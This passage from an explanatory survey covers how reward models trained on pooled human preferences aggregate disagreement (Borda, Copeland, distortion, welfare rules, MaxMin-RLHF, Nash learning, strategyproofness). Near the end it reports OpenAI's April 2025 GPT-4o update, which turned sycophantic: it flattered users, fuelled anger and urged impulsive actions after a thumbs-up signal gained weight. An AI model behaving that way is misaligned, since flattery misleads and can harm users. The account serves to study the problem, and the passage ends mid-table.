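Halpern and colleagues prove the connection for an idealised case with unlimited data, in which every option has its own freely adjustable score. Let d(y) be the share of y among the options that the developer draws for comparison, P(x over y) the probability that a random user picks x, and s(x) the fitted score. With F(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)), the Bradley–Terry fit minimises

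L = −Σₓ Σᵧ d(x) d(y) P(x over y) log F(s(x) − s(y)).

1. Raising s(x) slightly, while keeping the other scores fixed, changes L at the rate d(x) × Σᵧ d(y) [F(s(x) − s(y)) − P(x over y)].
2. At the best fit this rate is zero for every option, so Σᵧ d(y) F(s(x) − s(y)) = Σᵧ d(y) P(x over y). The right-hand side is x's Borda score.
3. Define g(t) = Σᵧ d(y) F(t − s(y)). Step 2 then becomes Borda(x) = g(s(x)), with the same function g for every option.
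4. Each term of g grows with t, so g does too. One option therefore has a higher fitted score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

The proof requires a best fit with finite scores. Such a fit exists if no group of options wins every comparison against the rest. Versions of the result date back to work by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo in 1929, and Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2024) restated it for language-model training.

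### A majority's favourite can lose

Step 2 guarantees that the model matches each option's average win rate, but it may get individual pairs wrong. Suppose three of five users rank X first, Y second and Z third, and the other two rank Y first, Z second and X third. If each first place earns two points and each second place earns one, X gets 6 points, Y gets 7 and Z gets 2, so Y wins although most users put X first. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) uses this example, with colours as the options, to argue against standard training.

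If all pairs are equally common, the fitted scores are 0 for X, 0.31 for Y and −1.24 for Z.

| Pair | Users who pick the first option | Fitted model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| X or Y | 60% | 42% |
| X or Z | 60% | 78% |
| Y or Z | 100% | 82% |

The model gets the majority preference between X and Y wrong, but its average win rates are right. Y, for example, wins 40% of its comparisons with X and 100% of those with Z, an average of 70%. The model predicts 58% and 82%, which also average 70%.

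Training the policy can then magnify a small gap in scores. In the standard method, the trained model's probability of giving an answer is proportional to the starting model's probability times exp(k × score), where k sets how strongly training follows the scores. If the starting model gives X and Y equally often and k is 10, the trained model gives Y about 21 times as often as X.

It is debatable whether Y's win is a mistake. Nobody ranks Y last, while two users rank X last. Halpern and colleagues note that the Borda count tends to select compromises like Y. Critics object that the method favours bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

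The influence of Z, which everyone likes less than Y, is harder to defend. Without Z, X wins by three votes to two. Y wins only if Z makes up more than a fifth of the options the developer draws for comparison, so the result depends on how the developer picks those options as well as on what users want.

Pooling comparisons also doesn't avoid normalisation. If users always pick the option they prefer and all pairs are equally common, the fit orders options as if each user's ratings had been replaced with ranks and the ranks added up, so Ana, Ben and Cho would again get C.

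### Majority labels and the Copeland rule

Many developers collect several labels for each pair and keep only the majority's answer. A reward model fitted to these majority labels ranks options by how many others they beat in a majority vote, which is the Copeland rule. In the example, X beats Y and Z, and Y beats Z, so X wins.

This protects majorities but discards more information about minorities. A vote of three to two now counts the same as a unanimous one, and the data no longer show that two users ranked X last. Since X never loses in the new data, the developer again has to limit X's score.

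Majority preferences can also form a cycle, as in the earlier example with 100 users. If three users rank the options X–Y–Z, Y–Z–X and Z–X–Y, then X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each by two votes to one. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, show why no single reward fits such data. A win rate of two-thirds requires a gap of ln 2, or 0.69, between two scores. The gaps from X to Y, Y to Z and Z back to X would therefore have to add up to 2.08, but the gaps around a cycle always add up to 0. If all pairs are compared equally often, the best fit gives X, Y and Z the same score, as it would if all three users were indifferent.

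Dong and colleagues add that a more detailed reward model can expose more of these cycles, because it separates answers that a less detailed one treats as identical. In their experiments, which included people's ratings of jokes and sushi, a model of intermediate detail often had the lowest total error.

Jiancong Xiao and colleagues defend standard training in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (2025). According to Dong and colleagues' summary, if a single person labels each comparison, pooled training agrees with pairwise majorities and selects the option that beats every other, if one exists. Assuming one labeller per comparison matches common practice better than assuming that the developer knows everyone's ranking.

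But one label can't show what the other users would have picked, so the guarantee can only apply to the majority among the labels the developer collected. Suppose a separately drawn user labels each pair in the five-user example. X is then the overall winner 36% of the time and Y 40% of the time, and the labels form a cycle in the remaining 24%. The protection may also weaken when a reward model can't distinguish between similar answers, because it then has to fit the average of different people's labels.

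### Near-duplicate answers

Language models often produce the same answer in several slightly different wordings. These near-duplicates can change the winner because Borda scores depend on which options users see. Suppose the candidates in the five-user example are four versions of X, one of Y and one of Z. X wins because Z makes up only a sixth of the candidates, less than the fifth required for Y to win. X also wins if there are four versions of Y and one each of X and Z, so the extra versions of Y make Y lose.

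Halpern and colleagues describe a fix by Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, who weight each answer by how much of the space of possible answers it represents. An answer's weight is the probability that it is the candidate nearest to a randomly chosen point in that space. The software then multiplies each comparison's contribution to the fit by the weights of both answers. Four near-identical versions of X share roughly the weight of a single version. If X, Y and Z represent equally large regions, each again has about a third of the weight, and Y wins as before.

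With this weighting and a small penalty on large scores, the effect of adding a near-copy of an answer on the fitted scores shrinks to zero as the copy gets closer to the original. The proof requires that users' preferences change gradually between similar answers. The designer also has to choose how to measure similarity. If the measure puts "take this medicine" close to "don't take this medicine", the two instructions will share a weight despite their opposite meanings.

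### Reversing a preference that everyone shares

When every option has its own score and all users prefer one option to another, pooled training gives the preferred option the higher score. Real reward models can't score each possible answer separately, so they calculate scores from shared features. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) shows that the simplest such model, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results, can reverse a unanimous preference. The result covers a broad family of fitting methods, including Bradley–Terry.

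For example, suppose ten people share a television and can choose between a blank screen, 50 minutes of comedy, 50 minutes of news, and a short clip with one minute of comedy and five of news. Seven of them value each minute of comedy at +10 and of news at −1, while the other three have the opposite values.

| | Blank screen | Comedy | News | Short clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value to each comedy fan | 0 | 500 | −50 | 5 |
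| Value to each news fan | 0 | −50 | 500 | 49 |
| Fitted score | 0 | 0.67 | −0.57 | −0.04 |

All ten people prefer the short clip to a blank screen, but the fitted model ranks the clip below the blank screen. Since most people prefer comedy to news, the model gives each minute of comedy a weight of about +0.0135 and each minute of news about −0.0114. The clip's five minutes of news therefore outweigh its one minute of comedy. Weights that ranked the clip above the blank screen would fit the comparisons between the long programmes less well. If each option had its own score, the clip would come second, just behind comedy.

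The theorem shows that such cases exist, but not how common they are. The linear model also leaves out the training of features, which developers often train along with the weights. However, Hollender and Kraiczy extended the failure to richer reward models. According to Dong and colleagues, Hollender and Kraiczy also showed that a suitable reweighting of the Bradley–Terry fit can enforce both unanimity and agreement with pairwise majorities.

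### Hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's inputs. It includes who the user is and what goal they had in mind when they answered.

Suppose two answers to a question about a medicine differ only in whether they include an allergy warning. Nine out of ten people find the shorter answer slightly better, a gain of 1 point each, but the tenth has the allergy and loses 50 points without the warning. If everyone picks what is better for them, the shorter answer wins 90% of comparisons and gets the higher score, even though it is worse by an average of 4.1 points per person. A model could give each person the right answer if it was told who has the allergy, but otherwise it has to choose one answer for everybody.

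As a partial remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues estimate a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single score. A wide range can reveal that hidden context is affecting the comparisons. They tested the method on chatbot data in which raters had judged some answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The method detected the hidden context and made the chatbot less vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful answers out of a model.

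### One comparison per user, or two

One answer per person doesn't show whether people disagree or choose at random, as with the 60 of 100 users who picked x over y. Suppose half of one group loves comedy and hates news, while the other half feels the opposite. A second group doesn't care what is on and answers at random. If each person answers one question, such as whether they prefer comedy or a blank screen, both groups split evenly on every question.

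Suppose each person chooses between comedy and a blank screen, and also between news and a blank screen. In the indifferent group, about a quarter of the people give each of the four possible pairs of answers. In the divided group, everyone who picks comedy over the blank screen also picks the blank screen over news, and everyone else does the reverse, so only two of the four pairs occur. The software can detect this difference only if the data record which answers came from the same person.

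Halpern and colleagues report that when each user's reward is a weighted sum of known features, one comparison per user is not enough to tell an indifferent population from a divided one. Two comparisons per user are enough to recover how users' weights are distributed, under what they call "mild structural conditions". Asking users to pick the best of three options can also supply the missing information under suitable conditions. Response times may also help, since they can indicate how strongly people feel.

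The distinction matters to a designer who cares about more than the average. If one option is worth 2 points to everybody, and another is worth 3 to half the users and 1 to the rest, the averages are equal. A designer who wants to protect the worse-off would choose the first option, but can't identify it from single comparisons.

### How much average satisfaction can be lost

Gölz and colleagues ask whether pooled training at least does well for users on average. They measure the loss by distortion, the worst-case value of

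(highest possible average utility) / (average utility that the method achieves),

where utility is how much an option is worth to a user. A distortion of 1 means that nothing is lost, and a distortion of 2 means that users can end up with half of what they could have had.

The calculation assumes that each user's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that a user picks x over y with probability F(β(u(x) − u(y))). A larger β makes people's choices more consistent. Using the same β for everyone assumes that their utilities are comparable.

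Differences in utility are hard to recover because choice probabilities level off near 100%. Suppose β is 5, and 20% of users value option A at 1 and every other option at 0. The other 80% value A at 0 and every other option at 0.1. When A is compared with another option, a user in the first group picks A 99% of the time, 49 points more than chance. A user in the second group picks the other option 62% of the time, 12 points more than chance. The first group's preference is ten times as strong, but about four users in the second group cancel out one in the first.

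Users as a whole therefore pick A in about 50% of its comparisons, the same rate as for any other pair. A gives them an average utility of 0.2, while each of the others gives 0.08. With only one comparison per user, no method can reliably find A, however many users take part. If there are many options, guessing yields an average utility only slightly above 0.08, so the distortion is about 2.5.

By making the weak preferences even weaker, Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below

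(β / 2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

when there are many options and each user gives one comparison. Pooled training can do worse than this minimum, but its distortion is never greater than the minimum squared, as long as nothing restricts which policy the agent may choose.

| β | Chance of picking an option worth 1 over one worth 0 | Chance of picking an option worth 0.1 over one worth 0 | Best distortion any method can guarantee | Upper limit for pooled training |
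|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 52% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 62% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 73% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

More consistent users thus make the problem worse. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) explain in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* that as β grows, choices follow the order of a user's preferences more reliably, and at the extreme they no longer reveal how strong those preferences are. For large β, the worst case for pooled training is at least about β, or roughly twice the minimum. An alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, reaches that minimum.

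The same bounds apply to Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where people compare answers from two anonymous language models. It also pools the results into one Bradley–Terry fit. Gölz and colleagues conclude that the leaderboard's top-ranked model could be much less useful to the average user than a lower-ranked one.

### When the starting model limits the choice

Developers usually keep the trained model close to its starting version by limiting or penalising the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two. Gölz and colleagues show that, under such a limit, the distortion of pooled training can grow exponentially with β. If the developer selects the two answers in a pair together instead of drawing them independently, the distortion has no upper bound.

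Their construction uses three answers, A, B and C. For example, let β be 10, and suppose that for 9,998 of 10,000 users, C is worth 1, A is worth 0.1 and B is worth 0. For the other two users, B is worth 1 and A and C are worth 0. A and B both lose almost every comparison with C, but B wins about 2.5 in 10,000 and A wins about 2.2, because the other two users strongly prefer B. If nearly all comparisons involve C, this small difference puts B's score above A's.

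Without a limit on the policy, this would do no harm, because C has the highest score and is also best for users. But suppose the starting model almost never gives answer C, and the limit prevents training from changing that. The agent must then choose between A and B, and it picks B. Users get an average utility of 0.0002 instead of 0.1, a distortion of 500.

These numbers require C to appear in the comparisons about 21,000 times as often as A or B, even though the starting model hardly ever produces it. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues show in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* that this kind of mismatch causes the exponential loss. In a representative case of pooled training with capped rewards, they find that distortion is roughly proportional to β times B, where B here is a limit on the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's frequency in the comparisons and its frequency in the starting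 model. If the frequencies match, the distortion grows only in proportion to β, which is the best possible rate. A developer can therefore avoid the extreme losses by collecting comparisons of answers that the starting model produces, but this does not remove the loss that comes from asking each user only once.

Worst cases are also a poor guide to typical losses. Brodkey and colleagues took people's ratings of four coffees, simulated one comparison per person and used other ratings to measure the results. Under Nash learning, which served everyone from the same mix of coffees, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.28, meaning that the best fixed mix for that group would have given its members 28% more utility.

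## Rules for choosing when users want different things

Standard training on pooled comparisons settles disagreements by a rule that nobody chose. A designer who keeps each user's feedback separate can choose the rule openly. One option is a welfare function, which combines the users' returns into one measure of how well the group does, and another is some form of vote. These rules differ in what they require of the users' scales.

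### Sums, products and the worst-off user

Suppose Dee and Eli can choose between two television schedules. An even schedule gives each of them a return of 2, and an uneven one gives Dee 3 and Eli 1. Both schedules have a sum of 4, so they tie under the sum rule. The Nash product multiplies the returns, so the even schedule scores 4 and the uneven one scores 3. The worst-off rule, also called the egalitarian or max-min rule, compares only the lowest returns, so the even schedule scores 2 and the uneven one scores 1.

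The choice can change if Eli has the same preferences but uses a different scale.

| Rule | Even (2, 2) or uneven (3, 1) | Eli's returns tripled: (2, 6) or (3, 3) | 3 added to Eli's returns: (2, 5) or (3, 4) | What the rule needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Tie | Even | Tie | A common unit |
| Nash product | Even | Even | Uneven | A meaningful zero for each user |
| Worst-off rule | Even | Uneven | Uneven | Comparable levels |
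| Majority vote | Tie | Tie | Tie | Only each user's order |

Changing the units of a user's returns doesn't affect which schedule has the higher product, because the comparison depends only on ratios. In the original figures, the even schedule doubles Eli's return, while the uneven one raises Dee's by half. Adding 3 changes these ratios. The even schedule then raises Eli's return by only a quarter, so Dee's gain looks larger. Returns must also never be negative, since returns of −2 and −3 would score +6, the same as returns of 2 and 3.

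Mandal and Gan (2023), in *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, argue for maximizing the product of users' returns, based on four conditions. A rule should prefer a policy that is better for someone and worse for nobody, treat all users alike, avoid sudden jumps, and depend only on the ratios between each user's returns under the policies it compares. They prove that only the product, or a rule that ranks policies in the same way, meets all four. This result depends heavily on the ratio condition, which assumes that going from 1 to 2 matters as much as going from 50 to 100. That assumption makes sense only if zero is a meaningful baseline for each user's returns.

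The worst-off rule fails Mandal and Gan's first condition because it rates returns of (1, 1) and (1, 100) equally. A generalised Gini rule avoids this by summing all the returns, with more weight on lower ones. With weights of 2/3 for the lower return and 1/3 for the higher, the even schedule scores 2 and the uneven one 1.67. This rule needs both comparable levels and a common unit.

Mandal and Gan also find that when the agent doesn't yet know how its environment works, the minimum shortfall in the product during learning grows exponentially with the number of users. However, the product itself can reach Hⁿ for n users and runs of H steps. Relative to that maximum, their upper limit on the shortfall grows only in proportion to n.

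Range scaling meets the requirements of all three welfare functions by setting each user's worst option to 0 and best option to 1. It gives the following results for Ana, Ben and Cho.

| Range-scaled ratings | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1 | 2.05 | 2 |
| Nash product | 0 | 0.29 | 0 |
| Lowest value | 0 | 0.55 | 0 |

B barely wins under the sum, but the product and worst-off rules exclude A and C because each is somebody's worst option. If the agent can randomise, the worst-off rule gives B a 71% chance and C 29%, while the product rule gives B 74% and C 26%. Sometimes choosing C helps Ben and Cho, who are worse off than Ana under B.

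These results depend on where range scaling puts the zeros. Ana might consider even C much better than having no agent. If the designer therefore put her zero a full range below C, her values would be 2, 1.95 and 1, and the product would pick C.

A designer can also maximise the sum while setting a floor on each user's welfare. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, show that a floor works like extra weight in the sum for users who would otherwise fall below it. They tested floors on the preferences of 2,387 people who had compared chatbot answers, and measured each person's welfare relative to choosing answers at random. Without floors, both maximising the sum and standard pooled training left some people worse off than random choice. Floors limited this harm but lowered average welfare, mainly because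 of a few people whose floors were hard to meet. The researchers described each answer by only 15 features, so the floors could not protect preferences about anything else.

### Training for the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) applies the worst-off rule to language models. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way of training these models on people's comparisons. The paper's method doesn't require knowing in advance which users think alike.

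1. It starts with several reward models and assigns each user to the one that makes that user's comparisons most probable.
2. It refits each model to its users' comparisons, then repeats both steps until the groups settle.
3. It finds the group with the lowest average score under the current policy and trains the policy to raise that score, with a penalty for moving far from the starting model.
4. It repeats step 3, so a different group may come last each time.

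In a small test with GPT-2, 80% of the simulated users wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. A single pooled reward model led to positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. This conflict was easy to resolve because a review can be both.

The larger test used Tulu2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, and three pairs of groups with opposing preferences. GPT-4 played the users, and the software sorted all of them into the right groups within four rounds. GPT-4 then judged how often each group would prefer the trained model's answers to the original model's on 50 prompts. The table averages these win rates over the three pairs. The accuracy figures come from one pair and show how often the pooled reward model predicted a user's choice.

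| Training | Accuracy, larger group | Accuracy, smaller group | Win rate, larger group | Win rate, smaller group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | | | 56.6% | 57.2% |
| Pooled, groups equal | 66.8% | 70.4% | 55.2% | 52.9% |
| Pooled, 2 to 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 56.3% | 48.2% |
| Pooled, 6 to 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 55.0% | 48.0% |
| Pooled, 10 to 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 55.0% | 45.4% |

When one group was ten times as large as the other, the pooled reward model predicted the smaller group's choices less accurately than chance. MaxMin-RLHF's advantage looks largest against this model, but the fairest comparison is with pooled training on equal groups, because Chakraborty and colleagues describe sorting users from two groups of equal size. In that comparison, the advantage is 1.4 points for one group and 4.3 for the other. With 50 prompts, one answer changes a win rate by about 2 points.

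*MPO* (2025), a framework for mixing models after training, argues that balancing competing goals makes MaxMin-RLHF unstable and that training several reward models takes a lot of compute. The rule of favoring the worst-off group also ignores group size, so if the software mistakes a handful of careless users for a group, they could determine the policy.

### Keeping each party's rewards separate

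Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, study the case in which the developer knows which party, such as a group of stakeholders, made each comparison. Suppose half the users value A, B and C at 1, ½ and 0, and the other half value them at 0, ½ and 1. Every pair ties in the pooled comparisons, so pooled training might pick A and leave half the users with nothing. With a separate reward model for each party, the product rule and the worst-off rule both pick B, which gives everybody ½ for certain. Tossing a coin between A and C would give everybody ½ only on average.

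Fitting a separate model for each party leaves little data for each model. Zhong and colleagues assume that all parties' rewards combine the same few underlying factors, so one party's comparisons help estimate another's rewards. They then score each policy by a cautious estimate of welfare, to avoid options that look good only because few comparisons cover them. Assuming that users report honestly, they prove limits on how far the resulting policy can fall short of the best one under the sum, product and worst-off rules.

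Using separate reward models or user groups doesn't solve the problem of scale. Comparisons don't determine a reward model's offset, so adding a constant to one group's scores could change which group MaxMin-RLHF treats as the worst off. A designer who applies the worst-off rule or the product to such scores must first choose a zero for each group, as range scaling does.

### Nash learning and maximal lotteries

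Nash learning from human feedback avoids the problem by using only the share of users who prefer one answer to another. Despite its name, it doesn't use the Nash product. If P(π over π′) is the chance that a random user prefers an answer from policy π to one from policy π′, the method looks for the policy

π* = the π that maximises the minimum of P(π over π′) over all rivals π′.

One rule is to choose a policy that no rival can beat more than half the time. For a fixed list of answers to one question, this policy is called a maximal lottery because it may have to pick among the answers at random. Zhong and colleagues use the same idea, under the name "von Neumann winner", for preferences that form cycles.

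If one option beats every other in a majority vote, the maximal lottery always picks it. Ana, Ben and Cho would get C, although it is Ana's worst option. In the earlier cycle with 100 users, B beats A by 40 votes, C beats B by 40, and A beats C by 20. The lottery picks A 40% of the time, B 20% and C 40%. Compared with always picking B, it loses by 40 votes when it picks A and wins by 40 when it picks C, so its average margin is zero. Its average margin is also zero compared with always picking A or always picking C.

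Users who like two answers equally don't distort the result if they choose between them at random, because half of them choose each answer. Maura-Rivero and colleagues recommend randomising the order of the answers to make this more likely. Halpern and colleagues note that exact copies of an answer don't affect the lottery either, but that near-copies can, however close they are.

Language models have too many possible answers for a direct calculation, so developers train the policy against earlier versions of itself, with a penalty that keeps both close to the starting model.

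Nash learning also achieves the lowest distortion that any method can guarantee from one comparison per user. Unlike the limit for pooled training, this guarantee still holds when the policy must stay close to the starting model. Halpern and colleagues explain that the policy is then compared only with others that stay at least as close to that model.

### Giving each view its share

When users are almost evenly split, a small shift in opinion can reverse the choice made by Nash learning and pooled training. If 50.1% of users prefer X to Y, both methods always pick X unless a penalty keeps them near the starting model. If a few people then change their minds, both always pick Y. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes picking each option with a probability that reflects how many users rank it first.

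A random dictatorship picks a user at random and does what that user wants, so each option's chance of being chosen equals the share of users who rank it first. But pooled pairwise comparisons may not contain enough information to imitate this rule. If half of the users rank X–Y–Z and half Z–Y–X, every pair ties. Every pair also ties if half rank Y–X–Z and half Z–X–Y. A random dictatorship would choose X half the time in the first case and never in the second, but the pooled comparisons are the same in both.

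Kim and colleagues therefore work out which first-choice shares are consistent with the comparisons and build a policy close to them. Since users who rank an option first prefer it to every other option, their share can't exceed that option's lowest win rate. In the earlier example with five users, the lowest win rates are 60% for X, 40% for Y and 0% for Z. These add up to 100%, as first-choice shares do, so they must be the exact shares.

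The method also limits what a group can gain by lying. If w is the share of users who rank an option first, they can't raise its probability above γ₁w + γ₂, where γ₁ and γ₂ add up to 1. With γ₁ = 0.8, for example, a group with 20% of the users could raise its favourite's probability to at most 36%. Kim and colleagues prove that neither the Borda count nor maximal lotteries have such a limit.

However, proportional shares don't account for second choices. For Ana, Ben and Cho, exact proportionality means choosing A a third of the time, C two-thirds of the time and B never. Compared with always choosing B, this would lower Ana's average range-scaled rating from 0.95 to 0.33 and raise Ben's and Cho's only from 0.55 to 0.67. The approach suits small, repeated decisions better than a single important one.

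### Losses that imitate voting rules

A developer can also keep standard training and change only the loss, the penalty that the software minimises when it fits the reward model. In *Differential Voting*, An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) design losses that imitate two voting rules. The Copeland rule ranks options by how many majority votes they win, and the Kemeny rule chooses the ranking that contradicts the fewest individual comparisons.

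If Δ is the score of the option a user picked minus the score of the other option, the two losses for a single comparison are

Bradley–Terry: log(1 + exp(−Δ/τ))

Kemeny imitation: 1 / (1 + exp(Δ/τ)).

Here τ sets how sharply the loss changes around Δ = 0. The Bradley–Terry loss keeps growing as the model contradicts the user more strongly, but the loss that imitates the Kemeny rule never exceeds 1, so when τ is small it roughly counts the comparisons the model contradicts. In the example with five users, the ranking X–Y–Z contradicts 4 of the 15 comparisons and Y–X–Z contradicts 5, so X comes first instead of Y, the Borda winner.

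The flat shape makes training harder. When the model is confidently wrong, with Δ/τ at −5, the Kemeny imitation corrects the scores only about 1/150 as strongly as the Bradley–Terry loss. An and colleagues do not claim that training will find the best scores.

Their loss for imitating Copeland's rule is less convincing. They prove that it gets the majority's choice right for a single pair, but a reward model has to fit many pairs with one set of scores. As the penalty on large score gaps shrinks, this loss also approaches a count of the comparisons that the scores contradict, which is Kemeny's criterion. Copeland's and Kemeny's rules both choose an option that beats every other one head to head, but they can differ when no such option exists.

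### A separate model for each user or group

Sometimes no compromise is necessary. If Ana, Ben and Cho each use a chatbot alone, it can give A to Ana and C to Ben and Cho. Few users provide enough feedback to train a whole model, so personalised systems usually describe each user's rewards as a mixture of shared components. Halpern and colleagues report that such methods can estimate the mixture from a few of a user's choices.

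A developer can also train one model per group, then let users pick a model, show them answers from several models side by side, or choose a model at random for each request. These options need fewer models than full personalisation, but people with unusual tastes may not fit any group.

Personalisation can narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already believe, so some researchers want to limit it. It also doesn't work when a system must make one choice for several people. A television in a common room can show only one programme at once, and a system that allocates donated kidneys can't give the same kidney to two patients. Even a private answer can affect others, for example if it helps one user harass another. In these cases the developer still needs a rule for choosing when users disagree.

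### When exaggeration pays

Users with fully separate models have little reason to lie, because their feedback affects only the behaviour they receive. When behaviour is shared, lying can get a user the option they prefer. For example, if Ben reports −1 instead of 0.1 for B, his range-scaled ratings become 0, 0 and 1. The sums are then 1 for A, 1.5 for B and 2 for C, so range scaling selects C, which Ben prefers, instead of B. Reporting −0.01 would have had the same effect.

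Ben can also gain under the worst-off rule if the agent randomises. By reporting −0.8 for B, he lowers the chance of B from 71% to 54% and raises his true average from 0.68 to 0.76. But if he reports −1, the agent never picks B and chooses A or C with equal probability, so his average falls to 0.5.

Users can also exaggerate when they give comparisons. In the example with five users, Y has 7 Borda points and X has 6. If two of the three users who prefer X falsely rank Z above Y, Y drops to 5 points and X wins.

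*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that users can manipulate both MaxMin-RLHF and the cautious sum of Zhong and colleagues. Under the cautious sum, one dishonest user can make the result almost arbitrarily bad for the group. In the paper's example, this user pretends to care strongly about a feature that matters to nobody, and thereby gains influence over things that do matter.

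### What it costs to make honesty the best policy

A rule is strategyproof if no user can do better by lying, whatever the others report. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that with k users, any strategyproof method can end up with as little as 1/k of the best possible average welfare, however much feedback it collects. Their proof uses a theorem by Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite, which implies that a strategyproof voting rule must either always follow one fixed user's preferences or choose between two fixed options. Average welfare is low under the first kind of rule when everyone else wants the opposite, and under the second when both options are nearly worthless to everybody.

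Extra assumptions allow better results. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that each user's reward is a weighted sum of known features, and that the agent can adjust each feature independently. Their method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, first finds the weights that make each user's recorded comparisons most probable (the maximum likelihood estimate, or MLE). It then takes the median weight across users for each feature and picks the policy that does best under a cautious estimate of these medians.

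Suppose three users assign weights of −1, 2 and 9 to a feature. The median is 2, and it stays at 2 if the third user exaggerates and reports 900. Apart from estimation errors, the agent turns a feature up as far as possible if its median weight is positive and down as far as possible if it is negative. The method is therefore in effect a majority vote on each feature, and users have no reason to vote against what they want.

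Estimation errors leave some room for gain, but the limit on this gain halves when users give four times as many comparisons, provided that each user's comparisons cover all the features well. The limit on lost welfare has two parts, which grow in proportion to

√(d/k) and k√(d/n),

for d features, k users and n comparisons per user. Going from 25 to 100 users halves the first part but quadruples the second, unless each user also gives 16 times as many comparisons.

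The median also doesn't reflect how strongly people feel. In the earlier example with the allergy warning, nine users have a weight of −1 for the warning and one has +50. Choosing by the median leaves the warning out, although including it is better on average. The guarantee can therefore hold only for groups whose median and average weights are close.

Random dictatorship is strategyproof even when features aren't independent. Each user's feedback matters only if the agent picks that user, who then wants the agent to know their true preferences. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that if rewards are weighted sums of features, a single model can match or closely approximate this lottery's average effect on each user, so a developer doesn't need a separate model for each one.

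They also prove that, with error-free labels, a model trained on pooled comparisons has the same average effect as letting a random labeller answer each question, which makes honest feedback the best strategy. This is consistent with the Borda example because their model gives each answer with the probability that the fitted scores imply, and the mix of questions is the same in use as in training. Developers usually then train the policy towards the highest score, which again gives labellers an incentive to push down a rival answer.

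The welfare loss from random dictatorship has no upper limit when a small group cares intensely about something that the majority mildly opposes. Wojtowicz and colleagues found only limited losses in four sets of human choices, about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers. In the kidney and food data, people mostly wanted the same things and differed in how strongly they felt. They disagreed more about what they wanted in the trolley and chatbot data, but neither dataset had an intense minority facing a mildly opposed majority.

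## Learning from the feedback of large user populations

Most of the experiments so far used recruited participants or simulated users. A service with millions of users receives far more feedback but has little control over who gives it. Some chat services train their models on users' approval of individual answers. Community Notes, a system on the social network X in which users write and rate corrections to posts, instead selects corrections approved by people who usually disagree with each other.

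### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI trains the models behind ChatGPT with several reward signals at once, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a GPT-4o update that added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

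OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A signal can lose influence even if its scores stay the same. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 0.2 higher than a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 0.5 higher. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the candid answer scores 0.13 higher overall. If the weights change to 0.7 and 0.3, the flattering answer scores 0.01 higher, and training then favours flattery.

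The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, so the thumbs signal probably contributed to the problem but may not have caused it alone.

Before the release, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the users' response and released it. The trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, which encourages sycophancy, so it was poorly suited to detecting it. OpenAI's release process had no separate test for sycophancy, and the company has since promised to add one.

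In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, OpenAI attributes the sycophancy to focusing too much on short-term feedback. It adds that a single default personality can't suit 500 million weekly users, and promises more ways to personalise the chatbot. Personalisation helps when users want different things, but it wouldn't necessarily prevent sycophancy, because a model that learned separately from each user's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings could flatter each of them in a different way.

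### Meta's Love reactions

OpenAI's accounts contain few measurements. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports many more from Meta AI, a chatbot whose users can attach a heart, or "Love reaction", to a message. About one message in 1,000 gets a heart.

They chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them tended to keep using the chatbot. If a user's share of hearts on the first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. For thumbs-up, the odds were 5% higher. These are correlations, so they don't show that earning more hearts makes people stay.

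The researchers trained a reward model on a million responses, 100,000 of them with hearts, to predict the chance of a heart. A response without one counted as 0, whether the user had disliked it or moved on. They combined this model with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, trained three versions of the chatbot, and randomly assigned users to them. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

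| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts (helpfulness 0.7, safety 0.3) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
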